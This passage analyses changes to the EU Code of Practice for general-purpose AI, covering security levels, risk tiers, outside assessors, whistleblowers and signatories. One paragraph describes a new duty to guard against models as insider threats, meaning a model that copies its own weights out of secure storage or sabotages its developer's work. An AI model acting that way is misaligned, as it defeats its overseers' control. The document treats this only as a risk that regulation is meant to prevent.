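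Many of the examples restate the old requirements in more general terms. Password policies became identity and access management, and email filters became protection against social engineering (tricking employees into giving attackers access). External security reviews and red-teaming, in which testers attack the company's own systems, became measures to take "as necessary".

The third draft entirely drops one item, limiting the number of people with direct access to the weights through unprotected interfaces. RAND calls reducing the number of people with access a critical part of SL3, although its experts disagreed about how far to go. The draft still suggests authorising only those who need access and auditing this at least every six months.

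The chairs said they were responding to complaints that the security measures were too prescriptive. Microsoft was among those who complained, but four of the eight standards or families of standards it suggested in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* were already in the second draft. The third draft still requires most of the security measures to be in line with such standards, so the new approach is not purely outcome-based.

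### What companies must protect, and from whom

Commitment II.7 covers only "unreleased" weights, meaning those that the company has not made available for anyone to download. Published weights don't need protection from theft because anyone can already get them. The commitment still covers the weights of a model on the market if people can use it only through a website or an API.

The commitment also covers "associated assets", meaning any information critical to training the model. The second draft gave unreleased algorithmic insights as its example, and the third adds training data and training code. RAND's levels fit this wider scope poorly because RAND designed them for weights, and its report doesn't cover how to protect code and data. Weights are huge files that a company can keep on a few secured servers, but an engineer can memorize an algorithmic insight and take it elsewhere.

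RAND researchers Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) later built a separate scale for protecting algorithmic insights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, they found that these insights spread through code, documents and conversations, and that protecting them depends mainly on limiting who knows what. They thought a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights. The third draft sets SL3 as the minimum for both.

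The chairs made four other changes to the security commitment:

- *Models as insider threats.* Companies must now guard against a model that copies its own weights out of secure storage or sabotages the company's work. The chairs were thinking of models that go rogue while a company uses them internally. The draft suggests sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a model can reach. RAND's examples of insiders are people, so its SL3 benchmark gives less help here.
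- *Riskier checkpoints first.* A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from some stage of its training. The second draft applied the same measures to all versions and copies. The third lets companies give priority to those that pose more risk, such as later checkpoints, which Microsoft had also wanted in general terms. Protection must still run from before training until the company deletes or releases the weights.
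- *More detail in public documents.* If a company publishes its Framework or a Model Report, it must describe its security in as much detail as possible, with redactions where needed. The second draft only set an upper limit on detail.
- *A duty to reach SL4.* The second draft "encouraged" companies to aim for SL4 or above if they expected state-level attackers to try to steal their weights. Under the third, they must research and implement security that meets at least the SL4 goal if they "reasonably foresee" threats from OC4 attackers.

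The SL4 duty is the most significant of the four. OC4 includes many of the world's leading state-sponsored hacking groups, and a company with one of the most advanced models would struggle to argue that none of them might be interested in it. But the company makes that judgement itself, and the measure sets no deadline.

### The draft's cyber-offence example

The chairs included a partial example of what a tier might look like for cyber offence. A model is in the unacceptable tier if it can completely automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no greater cost than human experts. The company must have SL4 security before a model reaches this tier, though the chairs note that "such mitigations do not yet exist and are the subject of active research".

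Suppose a company copies this tier into its Framework and tests a new model each time its effective compute doubles. At one milestone the model can automate most of what a criminal gang does, and the trend suggests it will match a state agency by the next milestone. The company must have SL4 security before the model reaches that level. If SL4 security does not exist, the company has to stop training or change it so the model stays below the tier.

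Keeping a finished model off the market would not be enough, because its weights could still be stolen. RAND points out that a thief with the weights can easily use the model without restrictions or monitoring.

So a rule about security can amount to a rule about when to stop training, but only if the company chooses to write it that way. The chairs stressed that the example shows the structure of a tier and does not endorse the content. Another company could set SL3 for the same tier and try to justify it. It would still have a separate duty to reach SL4 if it foresees OC4 attackers, and a model that can do the work of a state hacking agency would be an obvious target for states. The draft does not explain what a company should do while the security it must implement does not yet exist.

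(RAND was less pessimistic than the chairs. Its SL4 benchmark relies partly on technology that was not ready for production in mid-2024, such as confidential computing, which protects weights even while they are in use. But it called only SL5 "currently not possible".)

### Flexibility against checkability

The chairs had already taken an outcome-based approach to safety mitigations in the second draft, arguing that a fixed set might become outdated or even "actively counterproductive". In March they extended the approach to security. This lets a company replace a weak tool with a better one without breaching the Code, and fit its defences to its own systems. A fixed set would also help attackers, who would know which tools every company must use.

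The change will make it harder for the AI Office to check whether a company complies. The office can establish whether a company has intrusion detection on every device, but it cannot directly observe whether the company would "likely thwart" a cybercrime syndicate. The clearest evidence that it would not is a successful theft. RAND wrote that judging which systems conform to its requirements is "challenging and even controversial", and that its benchmarks are not "a compliance regime".

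RAND warned that a company can follow an overly flexible framework and still be insecure, while an overly prescriptive one can draw attention away from the company's particular needs. It put its own benchmarks closer to the prescriptive end, partly because companies left to themselves can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what good security requires. It also said that extra effort against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere, which is an argument for a minimum list of measures.

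Flexibility is much easier to justify for safety than for SL3 security. Few safety techniques are well established, as the chairs noted in December. RAND's experts disagreed about what was needed at all for SL4 and SL5, but at SL3 they disagreed mainly about details, such as whether to add or remove a few measures. The chairs could therefore have kept SL3 as the default benchmark and let companies depart from it if they explained why. That would have left room for better tools and given the AI Office something concrete to check.

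### Looser, unchanged and stricter

The looser provisions mostly concern what a company must write down or install. The stricter ones mostly concern when it must act, though many of them apply only once the company itself foresees a threat or judges a risk unacceptable.

| Direction | Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | Risk tiers | For every identified risk, on a common scale where possible | Required for four risks, no common scale |
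| Looser | Forecasts | Every tier not yet reached | Only tiers that depend on capabilities |
| Looser | Risk below the unacceptable level | Can be a reason to stop | Company considers more mitigation |
| Looser | Corrective measures | Defined in advance | Taken after an incident |
| Looser | Security tools | Required lists | Examples of how to meet the SL3 goal |
| Looser | Checkpoints | Same measures for all copies | Riskier ones may come first |
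| Unchanged | Choice of safety techniques | Up to the company | Up to the company |
| Unchanged | Reducing every risk to the greatest extent | Not required | Not required |
| Unchanged | Minimum security level | SL3 | SL3 |
| Stricter | Approaching a tier in training | Collect more evidence | Have safeguards ready first |
| Stricter | Staged release | Describe whether and how | Best efforts, where necessary |
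| Stricter | Models as insider threats | Not mentioned | Covered |
| Stricter | SL4 security | Encouraged | Required if the company foresees OC4 attackers |

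## Charges of weakening and overreach, and what the final Code did with them

Campaigners said the third draft was too weak, while companies said it was too burdensome. Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said its safeguards were "considerably diluted from the first draft". The human rights group WITNESS (2025) said the draft weakened them "to no clear purpose". The chairs had stated a purpose for most of their changes, though critics could fairly reject it. Boniface de Champris of the trade association CCIA Europe told Euronews (2025) that "serious issues remain", including "burdensome external risk assessments". Twelve European digital associations were milder, calling the draft "encouraging - but still insufficient", according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The Trump administration objected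 to the whole AI Act, which it regarded as anti-innovation and anti-American, Fortune (2025) reported.

Some critics thought the process itself favoured companies. Reporters Without Borders left the drafting on 2 April over "the tech industry's overwhelming influence in the process", according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations*. Later that month Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying, made a similar charge. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews (2025) that all participants had engaged "through the same channels". That is hard to reconcile with the separate workshops the chairs held for model providers, although the workshops don't prove that companies got what they wanted. The Commission's priorities had also shifted. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) noted that the Commission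 promised to cut red tape in its April 2025 plan for AI, while the Code had to add detail to a law from before that shift.

The AI Office missed the 2 May deadline, saying that stakeholders had asked for more time to give feedback (STM's *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025)). The final Code came out on 10 July 2025. Its safety part, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, has ten commitments where the third draft had 16. Most of the missing ones moved elsewhere:

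| Third draft | Place in the final Code |
|---|---|
| II.2 Assessment along the model lifecycle | Measure 1.2 |
| II.9 Adequacy assessments | Measure 1.3, in part |
| II.11 Independent external assessors | Appendix 3.5 before release, Measure 3.5 after it |
| II.13 Non-retaliation protections | An example in Measure 8.3 |
| II.14 Notifications | Measures 1.4 and 7.7 |
| II.15 Documentation and II.16 Public transparency | Merged into Commitment 10 |

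### Fundamental rights

The loudest dispute was over Appendix 1.2, the list of risks "for potential consideration" to which the chairs had moved discrimination. CAIDP, the advocacy group that had found the second draft too reliant on goodwill, called it "UNACCEPTABLE" to make assessing these risks optional. On 25 March, eight of the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for it. They included Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues, 2025), they complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was now "entirely voluntary".

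This overstates the change, because the third draft still required companies to assess any such risk that was foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities. But the chairs invited the misreading when they wrote, in their note on Appendix 1.2, of risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

The negotiators also argued that the Act uses a model's capabilities or reach only to decide which models belong in the systemic-risk class. Once a model is in the class, they said, its provider must assess all the systemic risks it poses, including those to fundamental rights. In their view, the chairs had confused the two steps by asking whether each risk came from advanced capabilities.

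The wording of the Act is against them on this point. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, a phrase the letter leaves out when it quotes the definition. Recital 110 helps them more, because it names bias, discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy among the possible systemic risks. A recital can guide how a court reads an article but can't delete words from it. The chairs were therefore entitled to ask whether a rights risk stems from advanced capabilities, but not to assume that it doesn't. (CAIDP relied on Article 56(4), which is a weaker basis. It asks codes to set clear objectives and take account of affected people, and doesn't mention fundamental rights.)

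Sixteen organisations and researchers backed the negotiators in CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). The chairs had claimed that other laws, and the Act's own rules for AI systems, deal better with some of these risks. The signatories replied that model providers have to address systemic risks whatever duties others have, and that rights risks depend on how a model is trained. This is a good reply because a company that builds an app on someone else's model often can't fix what the model learned in training. The signatories were also right that outside assessors would look only at the risks a company had identified. A separate brief, CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), went too far in saying that the draft omitted environmental risks altogether, since Appendix 1.2 lists them.

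The critics got much of what they wanted in the final Code. Samwald and colleagues dropped the "potential consideration" list. Companies must now list possible systemic risks under five headings taken from the Act, including fundamental rights. They "will draw upon" examples such as discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and child sexual abuse material. They then analyse the listed risks and decide which are systemic.

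The chairs, however, kept their legal test that a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. A company must now consider discrimination, but it can conclude that discrimination isn't a systemic risk of its model. The company has to describe in its Model Report how it identified risks, so the AI Office can at least see whether it followed the process properly.

### The four listed risks

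Others wanted a shorter list of compulsory risks. In *EU AI Act* (2025), Hugging Face, which runs the main platform for sharing open models, accepted cyber offence but objected to the other three. It thought the evidence for chemical and biological risks was thin and that loss of control was close to science fiction. It proposed moving all three to the optional list, at least until the first review of the Code in two years.

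The Act does not support this. Recital 110 lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and control problems alongside discrimination, and the definition of systemic risk covers "reasonably foreseeable" effects as well as actual ones. Hugging Face was more convincing on cost. The chairs expected the rules to cover only 5 to 15 companies at a time, but Hugging Face pointed out that small teams were increasingly matching the best models, often by building on open ones. Such teams would struggle to show that they had tested properly for risks that have no agreed test.

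*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, also opposed the inclusion of harmful manipulation. It argued that manipulation depends more on the finished product than on the model, and that Article 5 of the Act already bans manipulative AI systems. The first point has some force, because a companion app and a coding tool can use the same model very differently. The second is weaker, because Article 5 prohibits certain practices but doesn't require a model's developer to find out how good the model is at manipulating people.

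The final Code kept all four risks. Its definition of manipulation now covers people's beliefs as well as their behaviour, and again mentions damage to democratic processes. Small companies can now put less detail in their Model Reports and ask the AI Office for help with finding and supporting outside evaluators.

### Outside assessors

The lobby paper's main complaint was that the draft made external assessment compulsory. It cited Recital 114, which mentions internal or independent external testing "as appropriate". It proposed that the Code encourage external assessment, and only if a model posed additional risks, the company lacked the expertise to assess them, and qualified assessors were available. This was looser than even the second draft, under which either additional risk or a lack of expertise was enough.

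The paper is right that the Act doesn't require outside testing in every case. But "as appropriate" doesn't leave the choice entirely to the company, and a voluntary code can reasonably say when outside testing is appropriate. The duty was also less strict than the complaint suggests, because a company that looked for outside testers and found none could still release its model. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which was otherwise critical, praised this part of the draft for making it harder for companies to exempt themselves.

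External assessment kept its place in the final Code, though in an appendix. Appendix 3.5 requires independent evaluators to test the model for each identified risk, with exemptions for models that are "similarly safe or safer" and for companies whose search fails. Several details changed:

- Outsiders now carry out model evaluations. The draft had asked them for "systemic risk assessments", which is broader.
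- The exemption works risk by risk. If a new model is better at hacking than an earlier one but no better at helping to make weapons, the company may need outsiders only for the hacking.
- Small gains in capability no longer rule out the exemption if they don't materially increase the risk.
- The grace period until November 2025 is gone.
- After release, outside evaluators must get free access to the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) where there is one, as well as to the version with the fewest safeguards. This doesn't apply to risks for which the model is similarly safe.

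The lobby paper also objected to the qualifications for evaluation teams, citing a PhD as an example. The draft did not require a PhD, because it also accepted three years of relevant work. The final Code calls the qualifications "indicative", which is close to the paper's position. It also drops the draft's suggestion, which the paper had criticized, that companies try to test multilingual models in all major European languages.

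### Early assessments and regular reviews

Companies had more success opposing the model-specific adequacy assessment, which they would have had to submit to the AI Office within four weeks of notifying it about a model. According to the lobby paper, an assessment that early would have given a "premature, incomplete, and misleading picture", because in most cases training would not have finished.

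That is true of the timing, but the draft allowed for it by asking only for "available" forecasts and results and for plans "where known". The assessment was also meant to show whether a company could safely handle a model still in development, when someone could already steal the weights. A Model Report that arrives at release comes too late to show this. The Ada Lovelace Institute had welcomed the sharing of information before release and wanted it to be more robust.

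The chairs removed the assessment. Under the final Code, a company must have its Framework ready within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release, and give it to the AI Office within five business days. But the Framework describes the company's general approach and contains much less about the particular model. The full Model Report can arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and has an interim report. The AI Office will therefore usually know less about a new model before release than it would have under the third draft, which is probably industry's clearest gain in the final text.

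On regular reviews the chairs moved the other way, and restored two things they had cut in March:

- *Six-monthly updates.* A company must update the Model Report for its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip this if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model is similarly safe for every identified risk.
- *Adherence checks.* The yearly Framework assessment must again cover whether the company has followed its own Framework, including any departures and the reasons for them. However, the final Code only requires companies to send the AI Office the Framework and its updates, whereas the draft gave it the assessments too.

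### Incidents and near misses

The lobby paper asked the chairs to delete the duty to report "near-misses", arguing that the Act covers only confirmed incidents. But the draft asked companies to report known near misses only as part of a report on a similar serious incident. The Act requires companies to report "relevant information" about serious incidents, and an earlier near miss of the same kind is clearly relevant. The paper has a small point, because a company must keep some record of near misses to report them later.

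Near misses still don't trigger an incident report under the final Code, but they are now among its examples of reasons to update a Model Report or reassess the Framework. Samwald and colleagues also extended the period companies must keep incident records from three years to five. They loosened one deadline, applying the ten-day limit only to deaths, while the draft had applied it to any grave physical harm.

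### Whistleblowers

Marcus said the March draft had "seemingly stripped back" the whistleblower protections. The charge was only partly fair at that stage, because the chairs had moved the summary of EU law to a possible recital and added a promise not to retaliate.

The charge of weakening fits the final Code better than the third draft, because non-retaliation is no longer a commitment. It is now the last of seven "examples of indicators" of a healthy risk culture, alongside items such as anonymous staff surveys. The wording is broader than before, covering "any person" who gives the authorities information from their work and listing forms of retaliation such as demotion and legal action. But a company can argue that it has a healthy risk culture without meeting every example. The EU's whistleblower directive still covers workers at larger companies, so workers at companies with fewer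 than 50 employees lose the most.

### Publication and sharing

Hugging Face was disappointed that the third draft discouraged companies from sharing evaluations and research data. This was half right. The draft limited the sharing of test data, partly to keep it from ending up in other models' training sets. But it required larger companies to share evaluation tools and best practices where this was necessary to assess or reduce risk. In the final Code that duty has gone, and only a recital recognises the advantages of sharing. (Most of Hugging Face's other complaints about transparency, like CAIDP's, concerned the separate part of the Code for all general-purpose models.)

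The final Code also slightly reduces what companies must publish. They still have to publish information only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, but a summary of the Framework and Model Report is now enough. They need not publish any report for a similarly safe model.

### Security

The third draft required a company's security to meet at least RAND's SL3 goal. In the final Code, each company sets its own "Security Goal", naming the attackers it intends to keep out. The goal must cover insiders, "other expected threat actors" and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The glossary compares that last group to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation.

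These are roughly the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop, so the minimum hasn't fallen much, but the duty to reach SL4 is gone. A company that expects state hackers must include them in its goal, but the Code no longer specifies a level of protection against them. RAND's report now appears only as an example of guidance that a company can compare its security with.

The chairs also brought back a list of concrete measures. Appendix 4 pairs each objective with one or more methods, such as encrypting stored weights or checking the background of staff who can reach them. A company may use another method if it achieves the same objective, but must justify the choice in its Model Report. This gives the AI Office something specific to check, which the third draft did not. The list includes limits on how many people have direct access to the weights through unprotected interfaces, the one item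 the third draft had dropped entirely. However, the detailed protections mostly cover the weights, and the final Code omits the third draft's explicit duty to protect algorithmic insights and training code.

A new exemption also removes all these protections for a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This is sensible, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. But the Code doesn't explain how to compare models with different strengths. A company's model might be worse than an open one at most tasks but much better at finding software flaws. Calling that model inferior would defeat the purpose of the exemption, yet the company is the first to judge whether it qualifies. The exemption also covers more than theft, since Commitment 6 includes protection against sabotage. It applies only to the Code, so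 Article 55 still requires adequate cybersecurity for every model with systemic risk.

### Existing practice or a higher standard

Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, warned that the Code could become a document that "merely legitimizes existing practices" (Küsters, in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*). Marcus made a similar but milder point, saying that the Code would for now be more a useful compliance tool than a way of "robustly raising the bar".

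This worry was reasonable for safety techniques, because the March draft let industry consensus determine what counted as "state of the art". It was less fair for security, where SL3 was probably beyond what most leading companies had reached. The final Code addresses the worry by defining "best practice" as what providers accept as best, and "state of the art" as something that "goes beyond best practice". Companies can still argue about where the forefront of research lies, but agreement among them no longer determines what counts as state of the art.

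### Signatures and enforcement

CCIA Europe (2025) remained unhappy with the final text, saying that it "still imposes a disproportionate burden" and left signatories worse off than companies that didn't sign. The second claim is doubtful, since the Act binds both groups and a company that doesn't sign has to prove compliance in some other way. WITNESS, which had been very critical in March, now acknowledged "progress made" in the title of *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

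The law firm Slaughter and May (2025) noted that several large providers had said they would not sign the second draft, but most large providers signed the final Code. The signatories include Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the Commission's list as quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering. Google and Microsoft had lobbied against parts of the second draft. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently.

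Joel Kaplan of Meta, who had already opposed signing in February, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta still has to comply with Article 55 if it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office gained the power to enforce them, including with fines, only on 2 August 2026. That power covers models released since the duties began. For older models, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). As of early December 2026, there seem to be no public reports of the AI Office fining a provider under these rules.
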